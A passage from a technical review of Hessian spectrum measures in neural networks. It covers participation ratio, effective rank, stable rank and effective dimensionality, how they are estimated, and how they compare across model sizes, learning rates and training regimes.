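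- Continue a copy of the run at a lower learning rate. If the loss soon starts falling again, the more likely cause of the plateau is gradient noise or oscillation along directions of high positive curvature.

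## Computing participation ratio, effective rank and related measures

Lists of millions of eigenvalues are hard to compare, so researchers often reduce a spectrum to a count of the directions that carry curvature. If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the count is ten. When the nonzero eigenvalues differ, the count is the number of equal eigenvalues that would be equivalent to them. Del Giudice (2020) describes this idea for the variables in a dataset, as the number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance that would match them. There are several ways to calculate the equivalent number, and they can give anything from ten to a million for the same Hessian.

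### Seven measures on one spectrum

Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, such as G. Their sum Σλ equals the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The i-th eigenvalue's share of the trace is pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ.

For example, a Hessian might have ten outlier eigenvalues of 10 and a bulk of a million eigenvalues of 0.0001. Each group adds up to 100, which is half of the trace. But the squares of the outliers add up to 1,000, and the squares of the bulk eigenvalues add up to only 0.01.

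| Measure | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of nonzero λᵢ | 1,000,010 | How many directions have any curvature? |
| Numerical rank | Number of λᵢ above 0.001λ₁ | 10 | How many exceed a chosen cutoff? |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) | About 6,300 | How widely is the total curvature spread, including the tail? |
| Participation ratio (PR) | (Σλ)²/Σλ² | 40 | How steady is the curvature from one random direction to the next? |
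| Trace over largest | Σλ/λ₁ | 20 | How large is the total compared with the sharpest direction? |
| Stable rank | Σλ²/λ₁² | 10 | How many directions as sharp as the sharpest would give the same sum of squares? |
| Effective dimensionality | Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + a) | 109 at a = 1; 9,900 at a = 0.01 | How many directions do the data determine more strongly than a prior of strength a? |

The exact rank gives an eigenvalue of 0.0001 as much weight as one of 10. Because of rounding error, it also can't be computed without a cutoff. The numerical rank uses an explicit cutoff, but in this example it jumps from 10 to 1,000,010 when the cutoff drops below a hundred-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue.

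Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed the effective rank for signal processing as a version of the rank that varies smoothly. They proved that it lies between 1 and the exact rank and does not change when the matrix is multiplied by a constant. They also interpreted it using a random vector whose components have the eigenvalues as their variances. Given n independent copies of this vector, one can form products by choosing one component from each copy and multiplying them together. For large n, about rⁿ of these products contain almost all of the variance, where r is the effective rank.

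This differs from the number of eigenvectors needed to preserve most of the curvature. In the example, the leading 6,300 eigenvectors hold only 50.3% of the trace. Reaching 90% of the trace takes about 800,000 eigenvectors, but ten are enough to reach 99.999% of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

The participation ratio compares the average curvature with its spread. In this example, the earlier formula √(PR/2) gives an average curvature along a random direction about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for P eigenvalues, PR = P/(1 + c²), where c is the eigenvalues' standard deviation divided by their mean, about 158 here.

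The trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, compares typical and worst-case displacements. With a ratio of 20 and P parameters, the curvature term in the loss for a small step of fixed length is on average 20λ₁/P in a random direction and λ₁ in the sharpest direction, omitting a common factor. For a model with about a million parameters, the term is therefore about 50,000 times larger in the sharpest direction than in a typical one.

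Stable rank is so named because small changes to the matrix barely affect it, as *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes. It matches the number of outliers here only because all ten are equal. If one rose from 10 to 100, the stable rank would fall to 1.09.

### Why the measures have a fixed order

Four of the measures belong to one family. For an order q, define

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

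This is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of order q, which generalizes ordinary entropy. Ecologists use the same formula to count species in a way that takes account of how common each one is, and Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, apply it to matrices. A low order gives small eigenvalues more influence:

- At q = 0, every nonzero eigenvalue counts as one, which gives the exact rank.
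- As q approaches 1, the formula approaches the effective rank.
- At q = 2, it gives 1/Σpᵢ², the participation ratio.
- As q grows without limit, only the largest share matters, which gives 1/p₁, the trace over the largest eigenvalue.

D_q never increases with q. To see why, note that 1/D_q is a weighted power mean of the shares pᵢ, with exponent q − 1 and the shares themselves as weights. A power mean never decreases as its exponent grows. For any spectrum, therefore,

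exact rank ≥ effective rank ≥ PR ≥ trace over largest.

All four are equal when K eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero, and each then gives K.

Stable rank is the trace over the largest eigenvalue of the squared matrix. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved two results that place it at the bottom of the order. Stable rank never exceeds the trace over the largest eigenvalue, and

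(trace over largest)² = stable rank × PR.

In the example, 20² = 10 × 40. Readers can use this equation to check any published results that include all three numbers. If the numbers don't satisfy it, they came from different eigenvalues or different definitions.

Bartlett and colleagues also calculate PR and the trace over the largest eigenvalue after removing the k largest eigenvalues. This is useful for a Hessian because a single number for the whole spectrum combines two very different groups, the outliers and the remaining eigenvalues. In the example, both measures equal a million after the ten outliers are removed.

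Separate values for the outliers and the bulk can be recombined. *SPHERE* (2026) splits the entropy of a spectrum into the entropy of the groups' shares and the average entropy within the groups. If group b holds a share w_b of the trace, then

- effective rank = exp(−Σ w_b log w_b) × the product of (effective rank of group b)^(w_b);
- 1/PR = Σ w_b²/(PR of group b).

When 10 equal eigenvalues make up half the total and 1,000,000 equal eigenvalues make up the other half, the effective rank is 2 × √10 × √1,000,000, or about 6,300. The reciprocal of the participation ratio (PR) is 0.25/10 + 0.25/1,000,000, so PR is about 40. The results differ because the effective rank is twice the geometric mean of the two counts, while PR depends almost entirely on the smaller count.

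### Effective dimensionality needs a scale

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, derived effective dimensionality from a model trained with the penalty ½a‖θ‖², which acts as a prior belief that the parameters are near zero. If the loss is quadratic, the penalty shrinks the fitted value along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ to λ/(λ + a) of the value that the data alone would give. This fraction is close to 1 when λ is much larger than a, and close to 0 when λ is much smaller. The effective dimensionality is the sum of these fractions, which is the number of parameters that the data determine well.

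MacKay's eigenvalues come from the total error over the dataset, scaled by the noise level, so they grow with the size of the dataset. A network's Hessian usually comes from the average loss instead. If that loss is an average of negative log-probabilities over N independent examples and the prior has strength α, the matching scale is a = α/N. With α = 1, the effective dimensionality of the worked spectrum is 109 for N = 1, about 9,900 for N = 100 and about 500,000 for N = 10,000. Because the same spectrum gives such different values, an effective dimensionality has little meaning without its value of a.

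The bulk can dominate this count even when every bulk eigenvalue is far below a. In the worked spectrum at a = 1, the ten outliers contribute 9 and the bulk contributes 100, although each bulk eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller than a. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, computed only the leading eigenvalues of their networks' Hessians, on the grounds that the many near-zero ones contribute little. Correcting for the omitted eigenvalues takes little computation. When they are much smaller than a, λ/(λ + a) is nearly λ/a, so their contribution is roughly their sum (the rest of the trace) divided by a, and never more than that.

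Multiplying the loss by a constant also changes the effective dimensionality unless a is multiplied by the same constant. *SANE* (Wang and Roberts, 2023) avoids this by setting a to a fixed multiple of the second-largest eigenvalue, which fluctuated less during training than the largest. With a fixed a, the paper's count rose during unstable phases of training until it approached the number of Lanczos steps, m. A sum over m Lanczos estimates can't exceed m, because each term is less than one. Multiplying each term by P times its Lanczos weight removes this limit.

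### Negative eigenvalues

The formulas above assume that no eigenvalue is negative. If half of a Hessian's eigenvalues are +1 and half are −1, its trace is zero and so is its PR, although every direction is strongly curved. The shares pᵢ are undefined, and so is an effective rank computed from signed eigenvalues. Effective dimensionality fails because its denominator can approach zero. At a = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.99 contributes −99 and one of −1.01 contributes +101.

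One fix is to replace each eigenvalue with its absolute value. Roy and Vetterli's definition already does this because it uses singular values, which for a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Another fix is to treat the positive and negative eigenvalues as two separate spectra. The table applies both fixes to the ten eigenvalues from the discussion of negative curvature: 100, 10, 2, 0.03, −0.01, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04, −0.05 and −30.

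| Eigenvalues used | PR | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| With their signs | 0.61 | Undefined |
| Absolute values | 1.84 | 2.30 |
| Positive ones only | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| Negative ones only | 1.01 | 1.04 |

A signed PR below 1 cannot be a number of directions. It mixes two things, how concentrated the curvature is and how much of it cancels:

signed PR = absolute PR × (1 − 2ν)²,

where ν is the negative share of curvature. Here ν is 21%, which reduces 1.84 to 0.61. If the signed PR falls during training, the curvature may be concentrating in fewer directions, or the negative share may be rising towards one half.

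A third fix is to use G instead of H. All the measures are then well defined, but they describe a different matrix, which has a steeper spectral tail and no negative curvature.

The effective rank of H can exceed the sum of the effective ranks of G and R if one of them has negative eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank of a sum is at most the sum of the effective ranks when neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, and left the general case open. For a counterexample, let one diagonal matrix have an entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.0001, and let another have a single nonzero entry of −1 that cancels the 1. Their effective ranks are 1.1 and 1, but their sum has an effective rank of 100.

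Reporting the positive and negative parts separately, together with the negative share, is best for most purposes. The formulas for combining groups then give the absolute PR and effective rank. The signed PR is still useful as a measure of how reliably random directions curve upward, and it is the easiest of these quantities to estimate.

### The Goldilocks-zone ratio

Research on choosing a network's starting weights uses the signed PR in another form. Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, measured the trace of the Hessian divided by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Squaring this ratio gives the signed PR but removes the ratio's sign, which is the same as the sign of the trace.

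Fort and Scherlis computed the ratio for small image classifiers at random points at different distances from the origin of parameter space. It was high only in a range of distances they named the Goldilocks zone, and common initialization methods start networks inside it. At the distance set by one of these methods, Xavier initialization, the squared ratio was about 40. Nearly all random directions curved upward there, but only a slim majority of the eigenvalues were positive. Böttcher and Wheeler's artificial saddles also curved upward in nearly all random directions with only a slim majority of positive eigenvalues. For nearly all eigenvalues to be positive, the ratio would have to be well above √P.

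They did not compute the full Hessian, but restricted it to a random plane of d dimensions. This lowers the result. The d diagonal entries of the restricted matrix are all close to the average curvature, and their squares add to the sum of squares. For d much smaller than P, the effect is approximately

1/(measured PR) = 1/PR + 1/d.

The measured value therefore cannot much exceed d, and it approaches the true value only when d is much larger than PR. This agrees with Fort and Scherlis's finding that the ratio began to level off at d of about 40. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024) used d = 50 for some measurements, and at that d a true PR of 40 would be measured as about 22. This error matters little for finding the edges of the zone, where the ratio falls almost to zero, but it matters for comparing values inside the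 zone.

Vysogorets and colleagues explain the edges of the zone with the split H = G + R. The ratio is high when G is at least about as large as R, and near zero when R dominates. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all weights by c multiplies G by c^(2L−2) and R by c^(L−2), apart from the effect of the changed probabilities. G therefore shrinks faster than R as the weights shrink. When the weights are very large, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, and G vanishes because the matrix A does. Dividing the logits by c^L restores the original probabilities and multiplies the whole Hessian by 1/c², which leaves the ratio unchanged. Weights at any distance from the origin can therefore be inside the zone. A ratio near zero is a sign that positive and negative curvature cancel, and does not mean that only a few directions are curved.

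### Estimating the measures from products

The same Hessian-vector products can estimate both the trace and the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Let z be a vector whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. As with the random directions used earlier, zᵀHz equals the trace on average. The squared length ‖Hz‖² = zᵀH²z equals, on average, the trace of H², which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Podorozhny uses the average of ‖Hz‖² to find how much of the Hessian lies on its diagonal.

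The error of the trace estimate depends on the participation ratio (PR) we are trying to compute. With k random vectors, the relative standard error is at most √(2/(k·PR)), where PR is the signed version. For the worked spectrum, this bound is 22% with one vector and 2.2% with a hundred. For the sum of squared eigenvalues, the formula uses the PR of H², which is 10, so the bounds are 45% and 4.5%. When positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel, the signed PR is close to zero and the relative error of the trace estimate becomes very large.

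Two biases are easy to miss:

- Squaring an average exaggerates it. If the true trace is zero, the average of k estimates is still not exactly zero, and its square gives a signed PR of up to about 2/k. Multiplying estimates from different random vectors, and averaging over all such pairs, removes this bias from the squared trace.
- Sampling noise in the data adds to ‖Hz‖² and so lowers PR. If H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians on two independent batches, the average of (H₁z)·(H₂z) is free of this bias, because the errors of the two batches are unrelated.

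The largest eigenvalue comes from a Lanczos run, and gives the stable rank and the trace over the largest eigenvalue. Effective rank and effective dimensionality need stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ). If the run returns estimates μⱼ with weights wⱼ, first compute S = P Σ wⱼ|μⱼ|, the sum of the eigenvalue magnitudes. Then

effective rank ≈ exp(log S − (P/S) Σ wⱼ|μⱼ| log|μⱼ|).

For G, the effective dimensionality is approximately P Σ wⱼμⱼ/(μⱼ + a). The absolute PR is P²(Σ wⱼ|μⱼ|)² divided by P Σ wⱼμⱼ².

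### Why effective rank depends on the tail

The trace estimate includes the sum of the bulk eigenvalues but not their individual values. PR depends on the bulk almost entirely through this sum, since squaring makes small eigenvalues negligible. Effective rank also depends on how many eigenvalues make up the sum. The next table keeps the ten outliers and the bulk total of 100, but divides that total among different numbers of eigenvalues.

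| Bulk eigenvalues | Size of each | PR | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 40 | 630 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 40 | 6,300 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 40 | 63,000 |

Short Lanczos runs merge bulk eigenvalues, which distorts the effective rank. Suppose half of the million bulk eigenvalues were 0.0002 and the other half zero. The true effective rank would be about 4,500, but a run that merged them all into one estimate at 0.0001 would give 6,300. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, stopping early always overestimates the effective rank, apart from the effect of the random start, because the second and all higher even derivatives of −λ log λ are negative. An effective rank of G from a short run is therefore best read as an upper estimate. If it keeps falling as the number of steps rises, the run has not resolved enough of the tail.

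PR still depends on the bulk through the trace. Applying the PR formula to the ten outliers alone would give 10 instead of 40. PR should be computed using an estimate of the full trace, and a value computed from the leading eigenvalues alone should be reported with the number of eigenvalues used.

Numerical noise changes some of these measures much more than others. Suppose 100 million eigenvalues of exactly zero were added to the worked spectrum, and rounding turned half of them into +0.000001 and half into −0.000001, a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue in magnitude. The signed PR would stay at 40, because the errors cancel in the trace and their squares are negligible. The absolute PR would rise to 90, and the effective rank would rise from 6,300 to 300,000.

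For matrices observed with random noise, Thépaut and Verzelen similarly proved that sums of even powers of the singular values can be estimated much more accurately than sums of other powers. They therefore favour measures built from even powers. PR contains a sum of squares, which is an even power, but the absolute PR and the effective rank both need the sum of magnitudes, which is a first power.

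### One name for several quantities

"Effective rank" refers to several different formulas. *Differential Functionalism* uses it for the participation ratio (PR), computed from squared singular values. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) also uses Roy and Vetterli's abbreviation, "erank", for PR. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) notes that statisticians usually mean the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. Bartlett and colleagues call both this ratio and PR effective ranks. "Numerical rank" can mean either a count of values above a cutoff or the stable rank.

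Even with the same formula, the result depends heavily on whether the shares are computed from the eigenvalues, their squares or their square roots. For squared error, the eigenvalues of G are, up to a constant factor, the squared singular values of J, the matrix of output derivatives. If G has the spectrum from the worked example, the entropy formula gives 985,000 for the singular values of J, 6,300 for the eigenvalues of G and 10 for the squared eigenvalues.

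Researchers also apply these measures to objects other than the Hessian:

- Weights: Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, compute the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and divide it by the smaller dimension of the matrix, so it ranges from 0 to 1.
- Activations and gradients: Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, applies the entropy formula to a network's internal activations, where the measure is called RankMe, and also to gradients from 200 separate examples. The gradient version is the effective rank of the empirical Fisher for those examples, so it can never exceed 200.
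- Selected directions: Calvo reports participation ratios between 1.0 and 1.8, but for the curvatures along the leading gradient directions of single layers. They leave out the curvature in all other directions.
- Single eigenvectors: physicists use 1/Σvᵢ⁴, where v is an eigenvector of length one, to count the coordinates over which it is spread. They often quote the reciprocal, the inverse participation ratio.

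The participation ratio of an eigenvector is independent of the participation ratio of the spectrum. For example, a diagonal Hessian with P distinct but nearly equal eigenvalues has a spectral participation ratio close to P, but each of its eigenvectors involves a single parameter and so has a participation ratio of 1.

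## Making models of different size comparable

Measures of the Hessian spectrum grow at different rates as a model gains parameters, so a reported rise in effective rank may come more from how it is calculated than from a change in the network. Learning rate, batch size and training length also affect the spectrum, and researchers often change all three when they train a larger model.

### Adding bulk eigenvalues

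The earlier spectrum has ten outliers of 10 and a million bulk eigenvalues of 0.0001. If a larger model has the same outliers and ten times as many bulk eigenvalues, either each bulk eigenvalue stays at 0.0001, or their sum stays the same and each shrinks to 0.00001.

| Spectrum | Stable rank | Trace over largest | PR | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 40 | 6,300 |
| Larger, each bulk eigenvalue the same size | 10 | 110 | 1,200 | 3.9 million |
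| Larger, same bulk total | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20,000 |

If the number of parameters grows tenfold and each eigenvalue stays the same size, the trace rises from 200 to 1,100 while the sum of squares hardly changes. The participation ratio (PR) therefore grows thirtyfold and the effective rank about 600-fold, while the stable rank does not change. If the sum of the bulk eigenvalues stays the same instead, PR stays at 40, but the effective rank still triples. Reporting the trace and the largest eigenvalue at each model size would help distinguish these cases.

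### Power-law spectra

Now suppose that the k-th eigenvalue is k^(−s), for k from 1 to P. For large P, the sum of the eigenvalues

- approaches a constant, ζ(s), if s is above 1 (ζ is the Riemann zeta function);
- is about log P + 0.58 if s = 1;
- grows as P^(1−s)/(1−s) if s is below 1.

The sum of squares follows the same rules with 2s in place of s, so it approaches a constant when s is above ½, and PR then grows as the square of the sum. The effective rank equals the sum multiplied by exp(s·a), where a is the average of log k weighted by each eigenvalue's share of the trace. When s is 1, a is about ½ log P, which produces the factor √P in the next table. When s is below 1, a is log P minus a constant.

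| Exponent s | Growth of PR | Growth of effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Bounded | Bounded |
| 1 | (log P)² | √P log P |
| Between ½ and 1 | P^(2(1−s)) | P |
| Below ½ | P | P |

For s above 1, PR approaches ζ(s)²/ζ(2s), which Calvo uses as a bound for single layers. The next table gives exact sums for models with 150 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It includes the tail exponents that Meterez and colleagues measured, 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H.

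| s | Stable rank | PR, 150 million | PR, 1.5 billion | Effective rank, 150 million | Effective rank, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 230 | 290 | 180,000 | 630,000 |
| 0.96 | 1.7 | 480 | 660 | 600,000 | 2.9 million |
| 0.65 | 3.9 | 1.1 million | 5.5 million | 68 million | 670 million |

Near s = 1, a small error in the exponent matters more than a large change in model size. At 150 million parameters, lowering s from 1 to 0.96 doubles PR, while increasing the parameter count tenfold at s = 1 raises it by only a quarter. The growth rules also become accurate only at larger sizes when s is near 1. At s = 0.96, the effective rank should eventually grow tenfold when P does, but it grows less than fivefold between 150 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

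These values are not estimates for the real model, because a fitted tail need not extend over the whole spectrum. With s = 0.65 throughout, 61% of the trace would lie beyond rank 10 million, the end of the range in which Meterez and colleagues compared the tails. If the eigenvalues beyond that rank were zero, PR would fall from 1.1 million to about 165,000. Changing the head has an even larger effect, since making only the top 8,192 eigenvalues ten times larger would reduce PR to about 19,000 without changing the tail exponent. The calculation also treats every eigenvalue as positive, which is not true of H.

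### Width and parameterization

Theory gives the growth of the sums for very wide networks with random weights. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, studied fully connected networks with squared error, for which the Fisher matrix equals G. All layer widths, including the input's, grow in proportion to a number M, so P grows as M², while the number of outputs, C, stays fixed. They derived that the mean eigenvalue shrinks as 1/M, the mean squared eigenvalue approaches a constant, and the largest eigenvalue grows as M.

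Multiplying both means by P shows that the trace grows as M and the sum of squares as M², so PR does not depend on width. For many examples, the formulas of Karakida and colleagues combine to give

- stable rank = C;
- trace over largest = Cκ₁/κ₂;
- PR = C(κ₁/κ₂)².

Here κ₁ reflects the average squared length of an output's gradient for one example, and κ₂ reflects how much the gradients for different examples overlap. Both depend on the depth, the activation function and the variances of the initial weights and biases. For a three-layer ReLU network with one output and the variances from one of the paper's experiments, the participation ratio is about 15 at every large width.

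This resembles the case in which the bulk keeps its total, since the trace and the largest eigenvalue grow at the same rate. The result is a useful baseline, but it covers only random weights, and training changes the spectrum. When the number of outputs grows with the width, Karakida and colleagues showed only that the largest eigenvalue grows at least as fast as M and no faster than M². Language models are closer to that case, because their vocabularies are usually larger than their width.

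How sharpness grows with width also depends on the parameterization, meaning how the code scales weights and learning rates with width. Suppose all layers have width M, and the code writes each weight as w/√M and trains w. Ignoring biases, this divides every second derivative by M, so an initial sharpness that grew in proportion to M no longer changes with width. The network computes the same function and PR is unchanged. A plot of raw sharpness against width can therefore rise or stay flat depending on a convention in the code.

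The convention also affects what the network learns. In the scheme that stores w/√M, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterization, internal features change less during training as the width grows. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, scales initial weights and learning rates so that features keep changing at every width. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) finds that under μP, and under an extension of it to deeper networks, the sharpness settles at a level largely independent of width. Under the standard and NTK parameterizations, the sharpness comes to differ between widths during training.

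The best learning rate for a narrow network also suited a wide one when sharpness agreed across widths, but not when sharpness differed. Comparisons across widths are therefore easier to interpret under μP or a similar scheme. Meterez and colleagues used one called CompleteP and included its learning-rate multipliers in their Hessians to keep the layers' relative contributions stable across scales. Raw spectra that omit such multipliers are not directly comparable with theirs.

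### The edge of stability

Real networks often train at the stability limit of gradient descent, where the sharpness equals 2/η for learning rate η. According to Cai and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that under full-batch gradient descent the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then oscillate around that value, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. The rise is called progressive sharpening, and training near the limit is called the edge of stability.

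One explanation for why training doesn't diverge uses the third derivatives of the loss. When the sharpness λ passes 2/η, the parameters start to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The loss contains a term ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum along that direction. Gradient descent reduces this term partly by moving the other parameters to where λ is smaller. Wider oscillations strengthen this effect until the sharpness falls back below 2/η.

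At the edge of stability, the learning rate largely determines the sharpness, so it affects every measure that divides by the sharpness. Suppose a group halves the learning rate for its larger model, and this doubles only the largest of the ten outliers in the original spectrum above. The stable rank falls from 10 to 3.3, and the trace over the largest eigenvalue falls from 20 to 10.5. PR and the effective rank fall proportionally less, from 40 to 34 and from 6,300 to 4,700. The cutoff for negative mass also doubles. All of these changes would come from the learning rate rather than the model's size.

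For Adam, the relevant sharpness is that of the preconditioned Hessian. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the limit

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and β₁ sets how long Adam averages past gradients. At typical learning rates γ hardly matters, but β₁ does. The limit is about 38/η for β₁ = 0.9 and 78/η for β₁ = 0.95, so two groups with the same learning rate could find preconditioned sharpness that differs by a factor of two.

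Cai and colleagues looked for the edge of stability at over 3,000 checkpoints of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and added just enough positive curvature to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. They simulated training on this modified approximation at several learning rates. At many checkpoints, across all model sizes, the learning rate at which the simulation began to diverge was close to the one used in the real run. The two were no longer close after a large enough cut in the real run's learning rate.

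### Batch size and momentum

Cai and colleagues also found that the edge of stability disappeared below a certain batch size. Meterez and colleagues dispute this because Cai's simulations ran for at most 50 steps, so at small batch sizes they processed few tokens and could miss instabilities that develop slowly. Their own tests ran for up to 10% of the token budget and varied both the learning rate and the batch size. At every batch size, training was within about a factor of two of instability. The learning rate was the limit at a batch size of 1,024 sequences, as in full-batch training, while at 1 and 64 the limit was noise, which depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

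The longer tests are better suited to finding slow instabilities, but they cover only one model size. If Meterez and colleagues are right, full-batch sharpness at small batch sizes can stay well below 2/η even when training is near its stability limit. Two models trained with the same learning rate but different batch sizes could then differ in sharpness for reasons unrelated to model size.

Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, increases the difference between large-batch and small-batch training. With large batches, the stability limit for gradient descent rises to 2(1 + β)/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that with small batches, the curvature governing stability levels off at 2(1 − β)/η. For β = 0.9, the two values are 3.8/η and 0.2/η, a factor of 19 apart. The small-batch value applies to a different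 measure of curvature from full-batch sharpness, which can fail to indicate stability when batches are small.

### Critical sharpness at 7 billion parameters

Measuring sharpness in a large model usually takes many Hessian-vector products, and some fast attention code does not support the second derivatives these products require. Kalra and colleagues instead search along the optimizer's next update for the smallest learning rate η_c at which the step raises the loss. They define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. The search doubles or halves the learning rate until it brackets η_c and then narrows the bracket, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

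If the loss is quadratic, the critical sharpness for gradient descent is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. It therefore never exceeds the true sharpness, but it can change even if the spectrum stays the same. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and 10% of the gradient's squared length lies along the sharp direction. The critical sharpness is then 10.9, and it rises to 50.5 if that share increases to 50%.

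Kalra and colleagues applied the method to published checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 7B. The critical sharpness dropped quickly at first, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pretraining run and a further 50-billion-token stage. This rise is expected at the edge of stability, because the learning rate was falling for most of this time, which raised the stability limit.

The OLMo-2 result extends the evidence for progressive sharpening to a much larger model than earlier direct measurements covered, but some of the rise in critical sharpness could come from the gradient turning towards sharper directions. In a small image classifier with full-batch training, critical sharpness stayed nearly constant early on while the true sharpness rose. In smaller GPT-style models trained with AdamW, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness much better. The OLMo-2 result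 also tracks only one model over time, so it does not show how sharpness depends on model size.

### The early fall in sharpness

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the start of training in models with 93 to 530 million parameters. Sharpness was very low at initialization, jumped after the first update, and then fell steeply. They present this fall as the opposite of progressive sharpening, but sharpness in OLMo-2 drops early and rises later, which suggests that one can follow the other.

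Zhou and colleagues use the early fall to explain why language models need warmup, a period in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. When they cut warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled around the end of warmup. Over most of the range they tested, a higher peak learning rate needed a proportionally longer warmup.

The learning rate may cause part of the fall, since Kalra and colleagues describe warmup as lowering the preconditioned sharpness. Training the same model at a very low constant learning rate would help separate the two effects. Comparing models of different sizes at an early checkpoint can mean measuring one before the fall and another after it.

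### Tokens per parameter

Models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens are at different stages of training. Training on 14 billion tokens gives 200 tokens per parameter for a model with 70 million parameters, but 2 for a model with 7 billion. Published spectra also come from models trained at very different ratios. Meterez and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, Zhou and colleagues used 50 to 1,000, and OLMo-2 7B had reached about 570 by the end of pretraining. Zhou and colleagues did not test the effect of this ratio separately, so it could account for some of the differences between studies.

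One comparison confounds batch size with token count. Late in training, models trained with small batches were in flatter regions of the loss landscape than models trained with large ones. But every model trained for 20,480 steps, so those with the smallest batch size used about 10 billion tokens, while those with the largest used about 160 billion.

### A protocol for comparing sizes

1. **Decide what to match.** Equal tokens show what size does on a fixed dataset, and equal tokens per parameter show how a typical scaling recipe behaves. Equal loss comes closest to separating size from the prediction errors that weight R. If possible, run more than one of these comparisons.
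2. **Change one dimension at a time.** Vary width or depth, and keep the vocabulary, sequence length and data the same. Use μP or a similar scheme, and state whether the Hessian includes its multipliers.
3. **Control the optimizer.** Keep the batch size, momentum and weight decay fixed, and check at each size that the learning rate is near its best value. Repeat at least one size with half and double the learning rate. If this changes a measure as much as the change in size does, the size effect is not established.
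4. **Match the schedule.** Compare checkpoints at the same fraction of training, after warmup, and both before and after the learning rate decays. Report the learning rate multiplied by the sharpness, using the preconditioned sharpness for Adam.
5. **Scale the measurement with the model.** Use more text for larger models, because sampling noise grows with the number of parameters. For G with s near 1, m Lanczos steps resolve roughly m² eigenvalues at any size. A model ten times larger then needs about three times as many steps to resolve the same fraction.
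6. **Report the ingredients.** Give P, the trace, the sum of squares and the largest eigenvalue for G, and for the positive and negative parts of H. Readers can then calculate PR and stable rank themselves. Give the effective rank at several numbers of Lanczos steps.
7. **Cover a wide range of sizes.** From 10 million to 1 billion parameters, a pure power law predicts no change in PR for s = 2, a rise of 1.6 times for s = 1 and one of 25 times for s = 0.65. Over a mere doubling in size, the last two figures shrink to 1.1 and 1.6, which differences between training runs could hide. Train several random seeds at each size to measure those differences.

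## What has been measured as models grow

Most of the controlled evidence on size comes from small networks trained on a fixed dataset. In these networks, extra parameters add eigenvalues near zero and leave the outliers unchanged. There is much less evidence for language models. Researchers have published spectra of individual models with up to 120 billion parameters, but these models differ in training data, optimizer and fine-tuning as well as in size. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that reports the negative mass, participation ratio (PR) or effective rank of the full Hessian across several language-model sizes.

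### Wider networks on the same 1,000 digits

Sagun and colleagues widened a digit classifier from 10 to 70 hidden units, which gave it about seven times as many parameters. The outliers and the fraction of negative eigenvalues stayed the same, while the bulk grew on both sides of zero. The four widths they compared all used the same 1,000 training images, step size and number of iterations.

The fixed dataset explains much of this. With 1,000 examples in ten classes, G has at most 9,000 nonzero eigenvalues at any width. Any further nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian must come from R, which is small when the network fits its data well. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding parameters without adding data, whereas developers of language models usually increase both.

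A constant negative fraction also doesn't imply a constant negative mass. Sagun and colleagues plotted the negative eigenvalues without a threshold and found them orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. With a threshold of −0.001 times the largest eigenvalue, the negative mass could be close to zero at every width.

### Effective dimensionality after the network fits its data

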